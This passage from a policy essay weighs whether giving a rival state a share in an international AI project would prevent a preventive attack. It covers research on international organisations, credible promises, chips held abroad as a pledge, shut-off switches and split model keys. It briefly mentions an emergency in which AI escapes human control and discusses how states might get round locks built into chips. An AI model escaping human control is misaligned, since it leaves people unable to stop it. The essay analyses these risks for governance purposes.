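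The average pair of states shared 33 organisations, and the most closely linked pair shared 129. The United States and the People's Republic of China shared none before 1971. A militarised dispute is any overt threat, display or use of force that a government has authorised. Russett and colleagues controlled for democracy, trade, economic growth, relative power, alliances and whether the two states shared a border. They used each pair's memberships from the year before to reduce the risk of mistaking an effect of disputes for a cause.

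In simplified form, their model is

chance of a dispute = Φ(a − 0.008 × shared organisations + controls)

where a is a constant and Φ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The standard error of the 0.008 is 0.003. If memberships made no difference, a result at least this strong would appear about one time in a hundred.

Two neighbours with average values on everything else had a 9.3 per cent chance of a dispute in any year. Raising their shared memberships by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much pairs differ, cut this by 23 per cent, to 7.2 per cent. Making both states fully democratic cut it to 6.1 per cent.

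The 23 per cent reduction is for an increase of one standard deviation, which is about 17 shared organisations, judging by the published figures. If two states joined one more organisation together, their chance of a dispute would fall only from 9.3 to about 9.2 per cent. A shared AI project would be one more organisation, although a far more important one than most.

### A result that changes sign

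Later researchers have had trouble reproducing this result. In *Power Positions* (2006), Hafner-Burton and Montgomery analysed 149,403 observations from 1885 to 1992, including pairs of states that could hardly have reached each other. They estimated the effect of shared memberships in several ways. A positive coefficient in the table means that pairs with more shared memberships had more disputes. The odds are the chance of a dispute divided by the chance of none.

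| Version of the analysis | Coefficient | Effect of ten more shared organisations on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model, all pairs | +0.013 | 14% higher |
| Adding measures of each state's position in the network | +0.015 | 16% higher |
| The same, for neighbours and major powers only | +0.010 | 11% higher |
| Network model, counting only the first year of each dispute | −0.011 | 10% lower |
| Network model with a different estimation method | −0.012 | 11% lower |

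These results are all statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, so a researcher who ran only one version could have reported with some confidence either that organisations cause disputes or that they prevent them. Hafner-Burton and Montgomery themselves doubted that the positive result in the basic model meant much.

One possible explanation, based on the fourth row of the table, is that shared memberships go with fewer new disputes but longer ones, which carry more weight when every year of a dispute is counted. But *The Influence of International Organizations on Militarized Dispute Initiation and Duration* (Shannon, Morey and Boehmke, 2010) found that between 1950 and 2000 pairs of states with more shared memberships had shorter disputes.

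Studies may also disagree because they account for past conflict differently. A pair of states that fought last year is more likely to fight this year than a pair that has been at peace for decades, and many later studies correct for this. Hafner-Burton and Montgomery made the correction in every version except the last, where the coefficient is negative. But when Russett and colleagues made it on their own data, the link between memberships and peace became stronger. No single technical choice seems to explain the disagreement.

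The observations also aren't independent. When a coalition fights one state, as in the Gulf War of 1991, the data record a separate dispute for each member of the coalition, although there was only one war. *Disputes, democracies, and dependencies*, a re-examination of the research on Kant's three conditions, finds that measures of democracy, trade and shared organisations lose most of their statistical power once the model includes geography and such connections between disputes. The study also tested how well the usual models predict disputes in data not used to build them. It concludes that many frequently cited results suffer from overfitting, meaning that the models describe accidents of one data set along with real patterns.

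### Which organisations might matter

A simple count of shared organisations gives a body that sets telephone standards the same weight as NATO. Russett and colleagues knew this but thought any system of weights would be arbitrary. *Do Intergovernmental Organizations Promote Peace?* (Boehmer, Gartzke and Nordstrom, 2004) separated organisations by what they could do. It found no significant link with peace when all organisations were treated alike and the analysis allowed for how active each state was in diplomacy. The organisations that seemed to reduce disputes had a security mandate and well-developed institutions. An AI project with inspectors and the power to cut off a member's supply of chips would have more in common with those than with the average organisation in the data.

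Whether the members are democracies may matter too. Pevehouse and Russett (2006), in *Democratic International Governmental Organizations Promote Peace*, concede that the evidence on organisations in general has been "less robust and more problematic" than the evidence on democracy and trade. They argue that organisations made up mostly of democracies are better at settling disputes and making members' promises credible. Their statistical tests strongly support this, even after controlling for trade, power and each state's own form of government, and the effect extends to members that aren't democracies. If it carried over to AI, China might be less likely to attack a project run mainly by democracies if it were a member. But China would still have to trust an organisation in which its rivals held most of the votes.

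Shannon and colleagues come closest to the theory of preventive attack because they separate organisations that help with commitment problems from those that provide information. Only the first kind shortened disputes. This supports the emphasis that Fearon and Powell place on commitment, and is a little discouraging for Belfield's idea that an allied project could calm China mainly by giving it more information. However, the finding concerns how long disputes last. Israel's raid on Osirak was over in minutes, so an organisation that shortens long confrontations would have acted too late to stop it.

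Hafner-Burton and Montgomery look instead at the whole network of memberships, and define a state's prestige as the sum of its shared memberships with every other state. By their estimate, two otherwise average states with equal prestige had a 0.29 per cent chance of a dispute in a year, compared with 0.06 per cent for a pair with the largest prestige gap in the data. They suggest that when one state clearly has more social power, both can foresee how a quarrel would end, so they settle it earlier.

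That finding would slightly favour leaving China out. If the United States formed a project with eight allies, it would gain eight shared memberships and China would gain none. Assuming the United States started with more, the gap would grow and the odds of a dispute would fall by about 0.3 per cent. If China joined, both would gain equally and the gap would stay the same. This effect is too small to base policy on, and counting memberships does not measure whether China would be frightened of the project.

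Dorussen and Ward (2008), in *Intergovernmental Organizations and the Kantian Peace*, think most organisations are too weak to keep the peace directly. They argue that shared memberships help by connecting states to others that can pass messages or step in before a quarrel turns violent. Lupu and Greenhill (2017), in *The Networked Peace*, also consider it too narrow to count only the memberships two states share, so they study clusters of states with many organisations in common. If these accounts are right, a rival's financial stake in a project may matter less than whether other members can mediate.

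### How friendship can look like an effect

Even if every study agreed, the results could come from a selection effect. Suppose 500 pairs of states are friendly and 500 are hostile. Friendly pairs have a 2 per cent chance of a dispute each year, and hostile pairs have a 10 per cent chance. Joining organisations changes neither figure, but 80 per cent of the friendly pairs share many organisations, compared with 20 per cent of the hostile ones.

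| | Pairs sharing many organisations | Disputes among them | Pairs sharing few | Disputes among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly pairs | 400 | 8 (2%) | 100 | 2 (2%) |
| Hostile pairs | 100 | 10 (10%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All pairs | 500 | 18 (3.6%) | 500 | 42 (8.4%) |

A researcher who saw only the bottom row would find 57 per cent fewer disputes among pairs of states that share many organisations, even though membership has no effect on disputes.

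Control variables reduce the false effect only as far as they measure friendliness. Suppose half of the friendly pairs are allies, none of the hostile ones are, and the researcher compares only pairs without an alliance. That leaves 250 friendly and 500 hostile pairs. Among those that share many organisations, there are 14 disputes in 300 pairs, or 4.7 per cent. Among the rest, there are 41 in 450, or 9.1 per cent. Sharing many organisations still falsely appears to reduce the dispute rate by 49 per cent. Using last year's memberships wouldn't remove the false effect, because pairs that are friendly this year were mostly friendly last year.

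Real organisations choose their members this way. Donno, Metzger and Russett (2015), in *Screening out Risk*, studied states' membership of organisations from 1951 to 2000 and found that states posing a greater security risk were less likely to be members. Organisations with a security mandate and those with highly developed institutions were particularly selective. Researchers have sometimes found these same organisations to be the best at promoting peace, so the most encouraging results are the most exposed to this problem.

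Disputes may also reduce the number of organisations that states share. In a second analysis, Russett and colleagues found that a pair of states with a dispute in one year shared about two fewer organisations the next, other things being equal. They saw this as part of a virtuous circle in which peace and shared membership support each other. The same pattern would be expected if hostile states avoid each other.

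Selection can also work in the opposite direction. Neighbouring states have more to quarrel about and more rivers, railways and fisheries to manage together, so they fight more and share more memberships. An early study by Russett found more conflict among pairs of states with many shared memberships, which he and his co-authors later attributed to proximity. States may also set up an organisation because they expect conflict, which would make a useful organisation look harmful.

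Which states join international organisations may also be changing. Fairley, Pevehouse and colleagues note in *Democracy, Autocracy, and International Organization Membership* (2025) that research has consistently found democracies more likely to join. But recently several democracies have wavered in their support for international organisations, while authoritarian states have increased theirs. A control variable that accounted for which states joined during the Cold War may therefore work less well on newer data.

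### What would come closer to a causal estimate?

The cleanest test would assign membership by lottery. Researchers could get fairly close if an organisation admitted similar applicants at different times for reasons unrelated to their foreign relations, such as a backlog of paperwork. They could then compare how disputes changed among pairs of states that had joined and among pairs still waiting. The comparison would be fair only if disputes in the two groups had been following similar trends before anyone joined.

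Another approach requires an instrument, a factor that affects membership but has no other connection to conflict. Obvious candidates fail this test. Distance, for instance, strongly predicts which states share organisations, but it also affects which states can fight each other.

Russett and colleagues tried three statistical methods for separating the effect of memberships on disputes from the effect of disputes on memberships. The estimates differed widely in size and even in direction, so they published the simpler model with the one-year delay. Shannon and colleagues adjusted for the fact that states in disputes aren't a random sample of all states, and their result on shorter disputes held. This adjustment accounts for which pairs of states enter a dispute, but not for why some of those pairs share more organisations than others.

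Even a well-designed study would need enough cases. Suppose that a project with no shared ownership has a 1 per cent chance of attack each year and that giving the rival a stake halves it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 4,700 project-years of data for each kind of project. With fifty projects of each kind, that would take more than ninety years. Attacks on nuclear programmes have been far too rare for such a test, so statistics are unlikely to settle the claim about AI.

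### From ordinary disputes to preventive attacks

A study of militarised disputes measures much more than preventive attacks. A threat or a naval display counts as a dispute, just as an air raid does, and most disputes have nothing to do with stopping a rival's technology. The definition also leaves out secret sabotage, such as Stuxnet, because a dispute has to be overt. If a stake made covert attacks less common, or led rivals to replace open attacks with covert ones, these data would not show it.

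The organisations are different too. More than half of those in existence after 1945 had economic functions, and most own nothing that a rival would want to destroy. Russett and colleagues also had to leave out several isolated and hostile states, including North Korea and Cuba, because trade and income figures were missing. They think this made their result look weaker than it should, since such states shared few organisations and fought often. The gap is more serious for preventive attacks, because other states have considered bombing North Korea's weapons programme.

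The biggest difference between these studies and the case of a rival attacking an AI project is in the balance of power. The studies control for how unequal two states are in a given year, but in bargaining theory a preventive attack depends on how unequal the rival expects them to become. The usual measure of power combines population, urban population, energy use, iron and steel production, number of soldiers and military spending, most of which change slowly. A breakthrough in AI might not affect steel production or the number of soldiers until long after the rival had decided whether to attack.

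A study that averages over all years could find that shared membership reduces disputes even if it prevents none of those that come from a sudden shift in power, because such shifts are rare. Suppose that 200 of 20,000 observations involve a shift, and that the chance of a dispute without shared membership is 20 per cent during a shift and 5 per cent in ordinary years. That gives 40 disputes during shifts and 990 in ordinary years. If membership halves the ordinary disputes and has no effect on the others, the total falls from 1,030 to 535, and researchers would report a reduction of 48 per cent.

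The findings bear more directly on the danger that a project is destroyed in a war about something else, which was 3 per cent a year in the illustration of the two risks to an AI project. If the estimate by Russett and colleagues were causal and applied to wars as well as disputes, one more shared organisation of average importance would reduce that danger to about 2.95 per cent. A shared AI project might reduce the danger much more than an average organisation would, but the evidence for that would have to come from its design and its members' behaviour.

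## Would a promised share be honoured once the technology works?

If a shared AI project gives the leading state overwhelming power, that state can cancel its rival's share. This is the hardest objection to using shares to prevent attacks, because the share becomes valuable just as the rival loses the means to enforce it. The minimum share sizes given earlier assumed a perfect guarantee. Without a guarantee, the rival has to judge how likely the leading state is to keep its word.

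### How much trust would the rival need?

Let q be the probability that the leading state keeps its promise. Suppose it promises half of the future prize, the most it would offer in the worked example, and that the rival could hold on to only 5 per cent if the leading state broke its word. The rival also gets its usual 50 of today's prize. Waiting is then worth

50 + 1,000 × (0.5q + 0.05(1 − q))

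which simplifies to 100 + 450q. At the original cost of 100, an attack is worth 450, so waiting pays only if q is at least about 78 per cent. If an attack costs 300, it is worth 250, and about 33 per cent is enough.

Smaller promises need more trust:

| Promised share of the future | Trust needed if an attack costs 100 | Trust needed if an attack costs 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78% | 33% |
| 40% | 100% | 43% |
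| 30% | No amount is enough | 60% |
| 24% | No amount is enough | 79% |
| 20% | No amount is enough | 100% |

The 24 per cent row roughly matches the largest share that China could hold in MacAskill's project. If we loosely treat a share of the project as a share of the future, China would have to be 79 per cent sure that the founders would honour its share before it chose not to attack, even when attacking would do it great harm.

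A promise also has to survive changes of government. If each new American government had a 90 per cent chance of keeping the promise, the promise would have an 81 per cent chance of surviving two changes and a 73 per cent chance of surviving three. These figures overstate the danger a little, because the rival would keep whatever it had received before a government broke the promise.

The 5 per cent figure rests on the assumption that the leading state would only cancel the share. A rival that also expected to lose its independence might value that outcome at, say, minus 500. It would then need to be 90 per cent sure that the promise would be kept, rather than 78 per cent.

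### Why a sincere promise is hard to believe

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could easily do so. They call this policy "restraint". The paper covers one state's promises about its own conduct and leaves agreements among several countries to future research, so applying it to a shared institution is an inference.

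The inference seems reasonable because the rival's worry is much the same in both cases, but the leading state's incentives differ. Cancelling the rival's half share would gain it 450 in the worked example, probably far less than it could gain by dominating the world, so a smaller penalty might prevent it. Cancelling a share is also easier to do quietly, because a government can dilute votes, delay payments or restrict exports without invading anyone, and may meet little opposition at home.

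Patell and Guest identify two obstacles to honouring a promised share. The power-shift problem is that the promise has to hold in a future where the leading state is far stronger than it is now. A trillion-dollar fine, which sounds enormous today, might be trivial to a country that had automated its economy. The type-shift problem is that the leading state's intentions may change, because new people take office or because the same people find they like having so much power.

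They put the type-shift problem into a formula. Let p be the chance that a restrained government will have turned aggressive by the time the technology works, c the rival's cost of attacking now, and V the loss it would suffer from an aggressive government later. Even if the rival fully trusts today's government, it holds back only if

p ≤ c/V

If subjection would be ten times as bad for the rival as a preventive war, the rival attacks once it puts the chance of subjection above 10 per cent.

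### Signals that an aggressive state would copy

A government can try to prove its good intentions by doing something costly. Patell and Guest sort such signals by when the government pays and whether the payment depends on what it does later:

| Signal | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public promise that voters or allies would punish it for breaking |
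| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a foreign base |
| Reducible cost | Now, with the money back if it keeps its word | Assets held by a third party |

Sunk and instalment costs are poor signals of restraint here because an aggressive government has even more reason to pay them than a restrained one. Suppose that a preventive war would cost the leading state 100, and that domination would be worth 1,000 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would pay up to 100 for a signal that prevented the war. The aggressive one would pay up to 1,100, because it would avoid the war and also gain domination. Any price high enough to deter the aggressive government would also deter the restrained one, so paying cannot show the rival that a government is restrained.

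A government may keep its promise because it would lose something by breaking it. If that loss were more than 1,000, even an aggressive government would keep the promise, and the rival wouldn't need to know which kind of government it faced.

A damaged reputation is unlikely to hurt a country that much. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States appeared to gain. Other countries normally punish a cheat by refusing to deal with it later, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage might not need them. Its reputation would still matter somewhat, since a government might prefer being admired for its prosperity to being feared as a tyrant.

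Laws could also discourage a first strike, and Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more say over whether to launch one. A 2014 bill on war powers covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were expected to last, more than a week. Similar wording might not cover a first strike with AI-designed weapons, which might involve no troops and be over in a day.

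The leading state might also keep its word for fear of restarting a race that could end in catastrophe. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) estimate when two states would stay in an agreement enforced by devices built into AI chips instead of returning to a race. They find that a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe could be enough to keep both states in if winning the race is worth one and a half times as much as the present balance of power and the first state to leave would win 75 per cent of the time.

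A simple version of the calculation, with defeat and catastrophe both valued at zero, gives a threshold of about 11 per cent. If the first state to leave would win 95 per cent of the time, the threshold rises to 30 per cent. The leading state is closer to this second case once the technology works, so fear of a renewed race gives the rival the least protection at the stage when it needs it most.

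### Partial reassurance may be enough

Patell and Guest accept that their measures would probably not reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it to destroy other states. But they argue that real governments won't be certain of this. A rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to destroy other states. The rival may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the promise only has to last until then.

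The worked example supports this reply. Let t be the chance that the technology really will make the leading state dominant. If it won't, waiting is worth 550, as in the earlier example of uncertainty. If it will, waiting is worth 100 + 450q. When an attack costs 100, the rival waits as long as

t × (1 − q) ≤ 22%

The left side is the chance that the leading state becomes dominant and then breaks its promise. A rival that thinks the leading state is certain to become dominant still needs 78 per cent trust in the promise. The trust it needs falls to 56 per cent if it puts the chance of dominance at 50 per cent, and to 26 per cent if it puts that chance at 30 per cent.

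Like a modest stake, a weak promise could therefore work early on and then fail as it became clear that the technology worked, even if the leading state had done nothing to reduce trust. The reassurance might also make the rival think the danger is greater. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for secret AI weapons programmes could suggest that such weapons are coming.

A rival that foresees this has another reason to bargain early. Aarne and Petrie distinguish a promise not to threaten other states' security from an arrangement that caps or shares AI to keep the balance of power roughly as it is. Leading states would much prefer the promise, because it would let them keep pulling ahead. But a promise to leave nuclear deterrents alone can cover only the technologies that people foresee when they write it. By the time an unforeseen one appeared, the rival might be too weak to renegotiate.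 Aarne and Petrie therefore expect lagging states to press for a balance of power while they still have some leverage. In a shared project, that would mean asking for chips and working models now instead of dividends later.

### Chips held abroad as a pledge

Patell and Guest's most concrete proposal for a reducible cost is to hold chips in escrow, which means leaving them with a third party as a pledge. The United States would put a large number of AI chips in a country over which it had little control and keep using them remotely. If the United States broke its commitment, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Money in escrow would eventually have to go back to its owner, so a patient government could wait for it before breaking its word. Chips can stay abroad indefinitely because the owner can still use them.

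*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a neutral data centre that could serve this purpose. Both sides would guard and inspect it, and normally nothing could enter or leave unless both agreed. States could gradually move more of their chips there, each matching the other, so that neither took a large risk at any step.

The pledge would have to be very large. In the worked example, the leading state has future gains of 500 if it honours a half share and 950 if it cancels it. If its gains were proportional to the number of chips it had left, it would have to lose about 47 per cent of them before cancelling no longer left it better off. Few governments would agree to keep nearly half of their most important machines in a country they didn't control.

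The leading state could undermine the pledge by buying replacements, by finding algorithms that get more out of the chips it has at home, or by taking the hostage chips back. Patell and Guest note that the custodian could destroy the chips as soon as it saw an attack begin, so the leading state would have to strike its rival and the custodian at the same moment. The pledge also loses value as newer chips appear, and the leading state would have to decide whether to keep adding to it when it had the least need to reassure anyone.

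Putting the chips abroad might not remove them from American control. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* reviews 775 data centre projects outside the United States and finds that American companies operate 48 per cent of them, measured by investment. The US government could give orders to those companies, so a credible pledge would need a foreign operator as well as a foreign site.

Holding chips as security for the promised share could well provoke a state to seize them. Harack and colleagues warn that the country hosting the hardware can always take it by force. If the chips were in China, Beijing might prefer keeping them to receiving its share. A small neutral country would be a safer custodian, but only as long as neither side sent troops. Harack and colleagues suggest that each side might reserve the right to wipe or destroy the computers to keep secrets from being captured, but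 a false alarm could then lead one side to destroy the pledged chips.

### Data centres in several countries

Forethought's draft treaty would put half of the project's computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries, much as the planners of 1946 wanted to spread atomic plants. If the United States seized the American half and its partners cut off the rest, it would keep everything that half the machines produced. Under the treaty it would get 52 per cent of the whole project's profits, so on this crude comparison it has no reason to cheat.

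But a trained model can be copied, and half of the machines might run it well enough to secure a decisive lead. The arrangement stops protecting the partners once the United States can replace the computing power it has lost. The partners could delay that because no single state has a complete supply chain for the most advanced chips, as Aarne and Petrie point out. Several of the founders are essential to that supply chain.

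Spreading the data centres could also set off a scramble to seize them. If Germany heard, even falsely, that Washington was about to take over the American sites, its best protection would be to take over the German ones first.

### Shut-off switches

Forethought would also give the leaders of all the founding countries access to switches that could shut the data centres down. MacAskill wants to stop the United States from taking sole control after the project has built AGI. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks (2023)* had already proposed a shared switch for the United States, Britain, China and others, but mainly for an emergency in which AI escaped human control. Every government would presumably want the switch to work in that emergency, whereas a switch that protects a rival's share has to work even if the government that controls the data centre opposes its use.

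Aarne and Petrie describe a way to build the switch into the chips. Each chip would stop working unless its coded licence was regularly renewed. If each bloc of countries could withhold licences from the others, a lagging state could demand that the leader slow down or share its technology. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a less explosive form of MAIM. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, lists joint off-switches among the ways to make MAIM more stable.

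A government that held the chips would have time to look for a way around the lock. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute (2025)* proposes secure enclosures for such chips and acknowledges that the enclosures would have to resist even highly motivated states. Patell and Guest think the technology could still need several years of development. In the worst failure Aarne and Petrie consider, one state secretly unlocks its own chips while everyone else's stay locked. The other states would then be worse off than if they had never accepted the locks.

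A switch also has no effect on chips that don't have one. Barnett and Scher argue that countries may need to agree early that they will avoid secrecy, or they will never trust a shared off switch. Among other things, they suggest banning data centres in bunkers and on submarines.

Even a perfect lock becomes less useful over time. It can stop the chips but can't undo what they have already produced, such as a new weapon that works without AI. Using the lock also does more harm as economies come to depend on AI, a problem that Hendrycks and colleagues raise about shutting down AI in general. China would hesitate to switch off a project that its own hospitals and factories relied on.

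It is hard to decide who should control the switch. If any one government can shut down the project, it can threaten to do so to extract concessions from the others. Aarne and Petrie suggest preventing this by letting a chip run with a licence from any one of several major states, so that all of them would have to agree to disable it. But the United States could then license its own chips whatever China did, so China's switch would give it no protection.

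A switch that let China shut down the project on its own might provoke the break it was meant to prevent. If China learned that American engineers would soon be able to bypass the switch, it would have a reason to use it at once. The United States, expecting this, would have a reason to seize the controls first. This is the commitment problem again, though using the switch or seizing the controls would be much less destructive than an air strike.

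Patell and Guest consider making the punishment automatic so that governments no longer decide whether to impose it. For example, a system might cut power to important military data centres if sensors detected an American first strike. They compare this to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which a complaint of serious violations would bring back UN sanctions after a set period unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. An automatic switch would leave less room for threats, but an adversary might trigger it with faked evidence. If there were a way to cancel a false alarm, a dominant state could also use it to escape punishment.

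### A model that no country can unlock alone

Forethought's last safeguard is to encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, if technically feasible. Two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, would have to agree to unlock them. Harack and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for two parties, in which equipment at the data centre uses both parties' keys to encrypt everything that leaves, so neither can read it alone.

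This guarantee is the least likely of the four to provoke a seizure, because one part of the weights is useless without the others. But the project has to unlock the model to use it. The weights are then inside the chips of a working data centre, and whoever controls the building can try to extract them. Harack and colleagues say that physical access greatly weakens such protections, and that experts don't believe any civilian AI data centre could withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber forces.

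The United States might not need to steal anything, because it could put pressure on five of its partners, some of which depend on it for their defence. It could also train another model, since the American companies that built the first one would still know how. A guarantee that covers one AI system may not cover the next, which the first may have helped to build. Patell and Guest call this the succession problem.

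Aarne and Petrie suggest a more durable way to share access, in which the project would install a copy of each model on locked chips in the rival's own country. The rival could use it in private but couldn't extract the weights or remove the safeguards, and the leading state couldn't take the copy back. This would protect the rival's access to existing models without any further promise, but the rival would still have to trust the leading state to share the next version.

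To prevent an attack, the rival's share has to survive if the leading state breaks its promise, but disappear if the rival destroys the project. Chips and models on the rival's own soil are hard for the leading state to take back, but the rival would also keep them after an attack. Dividends from a jointly run project would stop if the rival destroyed it, but the leading state could also withhold them.

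### Do guarantees among allies help China?

Forethought's plan gives the switches and the parts of the model only to founding members. China would hold neither, even if it later joined as an ordinary member. If it stayed outside the project, it would have the founders' promise to respect its sovereignty but no way to enforce that promise itself.

China would gain something if the allies used their powers on its behalf. If there is a 50 per cent chance that Washington will try to cancel China's share, and the allies would stop one attempt in five, the chance that the promise is kept rises from 50 to 60 per cent. If the losses from an attack are as originally assumed, even a half share, which nobody is offering, would need a 78 per cent chance of being honoured for China to prefer it to attacking.

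The allies have good reasons to stop the United States from taking the project away from them, but much weaker reasons to protect China's dividends. They would also gain if China's share were cancelled, and the founders together have enough votes to cancel it. The allies could also use their control over the chip supply against outsiders. Under the Secure Chips Agreement that Belfield proposes alongside his allied project, member states could withhold advanced chips from any country that set itself up as a haven for unregulated AI.

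Aarne and Petrie consider when outsiders could trust chips whose security parts come from two rival blocs. Each bloc's parts would check the other's, so a third country would be safe as long as the two blocs didn't collude. The founders of Forethought's project are nearly all American allies, and China would expect them to collude. The founders' switches would reassure China mainly about an American leader trying to seize the project against the allies' wishes. They would hardly reassure China about a decision that the allies supported.

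## What does admitting a rival cost, and what happens to states left out?

A leading state has practical reasons to keep a rival away from the switches and the model weights, because a rival that joins a project learns how it works and could use that knowledge to catch up or plan an attack. But a rival left outside loses nothing if somebody destroys the project, and it may fear the project more.

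### What an inspector learns

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that states seldom agree to limit weapons, even when an agreement would save both sides money, partly because inspectors may learn how to attack the state they inspect. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this can't be the whole explanation, because a state can prove that it isn't cheating by letting the other side look wherever it likes.

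In one model, one state could build a new weapon and another wants to stop it. For a deal to hold, inspectors must be likely enough to notice cheating that the first state won't try it. But they must not learn so much that the second state would do better by attacking, or by building up its own forces, than by keeping the deal.

If we ignore the model's discount for later rewards, the first condition is

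(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon in a given round, and τ is the chance that inspectors notice an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other state can offer for compliance. G is how much better off the cheating state would be with the weapon than under punishment, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the cheating state's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain.

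Suppose, with invented values, that S is 100, G is 500 and k is 10. If a secret effort has a 10 per cent chance of success, the deal holds as long as inspectors would notice the effort at least 33 per cent of the time. If the chance of success is 20 per cent, they must notice it about 88 per cent of the time. Suppose also that any inspection able to catch more than 60 per cent of cheating would reveal enough to make an attack attractive. Then only the first deal is possible, even though both governments would prefer the second to an arms race.

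Coe and Vaynman's main example is Iraq between the wars of 1991 and 2003. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, though it hoped to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States couldn't confirm this by spying, and inspectors most needed to see the places that also protected Saddam Hussein. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the programmes and guarding him. Meanwhile, the United States was helping his opponents plan his overthrow, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams.

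Nearly all of Iraq's obstruction of inspectors happened at sites of this kind. Senior American officials took it as evidence of hidden weapons, and that inference contributed to the invasion of 2003. Coe and Vaynman argue that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspection and avoided the war. That seems too strong, because if Washington wanted Saddam gone anyway, as its support for coup plots suggests, proof that he had disarmed might not have prevented the invasion.

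In a shared AI project, both sides would face the trade-off. Foreign engineers who could check that nobody was diverting the project to military use would also learn where it was vulnerable. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, accepts that sharing technology may reduce a rival's hostility but warns that it also tends to increase the rival's ability to attack. The rival would also have to open its own data centres, or the leading state couldn't be sure that the rival had no secret project.

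Sometimes negotiators can design an inspection that reveals less. In the early 1980s the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union inspect each other's missile sites anywhere and at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept such inspections itself. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the two sides agreed on a narrower check, using a sensor at a factory gate that could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. A device that reported only the size of a data centre's training runs would apply the same idea to AI.

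### Is AI in a "dead zone"?

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) rates 24 military technologies on two properties: how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Together, these properties explain fairly well which technologies states have managed to limit.

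| | A few specialised uses | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since 1970: several agreements | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspection |
| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner a "dead zone" for arms control. The superpowers tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban weapons against satellites. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle, since a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also wreck one. Only inspections could have settled such questions, and the United States thought they would expose too much about its other military and commercial systems. The two governments did agree to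 intrusive inspections of missiles in 1987, so mutual hostility can't fully explain the failure.

In a chapter of the Kreps collection, Vaynman and Volpe argue that inspecting AI would reveal more about the rest of a country's military and economy than inspecting a nuclear plant does. The same model might plan deliveries for a supermarket and for an army. To find out whether it has a military use, an inspector might have to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owners use it. Inspectors at a nuclear plant also have trouble telling civilian from military work, but they learn little there about a country's conventional forces or its banks.

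An alternative proposal is a cartel of the leading states and companies, which would presumably include China. Members would make military AI recognisable, for example with digital watermarks or by running it on special chips, and impose stricter rules on outsiders. Its proponents expect companies to join so that they can sell to governments and avoid losing markets. American chemical firms had a similar reason to take part in the Chemical Weapons Convention, because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

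The cartel would make rivals' weapons easier to see, but it wouldn't give anyone a stake in a project. Vaynman and Volpe also say that it could work only if the first state to reach AGI didn't gain a massive advantage for eliminating its adversaries, and if nobody could keep a secret lead for long. Under those conditions, a rival would have little reason for a preventive attack even without the cartel.

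The dead zone may also be smaller than Vaynman and Volpe suggest. The idea fits the uses of AI models better than the machines that train them. Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because spies could see the ships under construction. Large data centres are about as hard to hide. Vaynman and Volpe think AI lacks the choke points of technologies that need specialised factories, and they cite China's progress despite American chip controls. But the delays Chinese developers reported in November 2026 suggest that advanced chips are a choke point. An agreement on computing power might therefore be feasible even if an agreement on military uses isn't.

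### Leaks and secret projects

Members of a shared project would also learn how to build a competing one. In the example above, suppose that taking part raised a member's chance of succeeding in a secret effort from 10 to 20 per cent. Inspectors would then have to detect 88 per cent of cheating instead of 33. Admitting a rival therefore increases the need for the intrusive inspections that the rival is least likely to accept.

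Even if a member obeyed every rule, its staff would bring knowledge home. A member that meant to cheat could send its second-best engineers to the shared laboratory and keep the best for its own laboratory. A leading state would have to assume, as Bostrom does, that parallel work of some kind would continue.

The leading state would see sharing know-how with a rival as a loss. But as in the 1940s, a rival that is catching up has less need to attack, though the leading state may be tempted to strike while it is still ahead. Know-how is also a more reliable benefit to the rival than dividends, because the leading state can't take it back.

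Supporters of sharing can reply that a leading state need not reveal how a model works to let others use it. A customer sends questions over the internet and gets answers back, while the weights stay in the data centre. Forethought's plan would offer outsiders this kind of access.

But developers can collect a strong model's answers and train their own model on them, a technique called distillation. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) drew on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents. These documents show Chinese organisations using the output of leading American models in increasingly sophisticated ways, partly to make up for the chips they can't buy.

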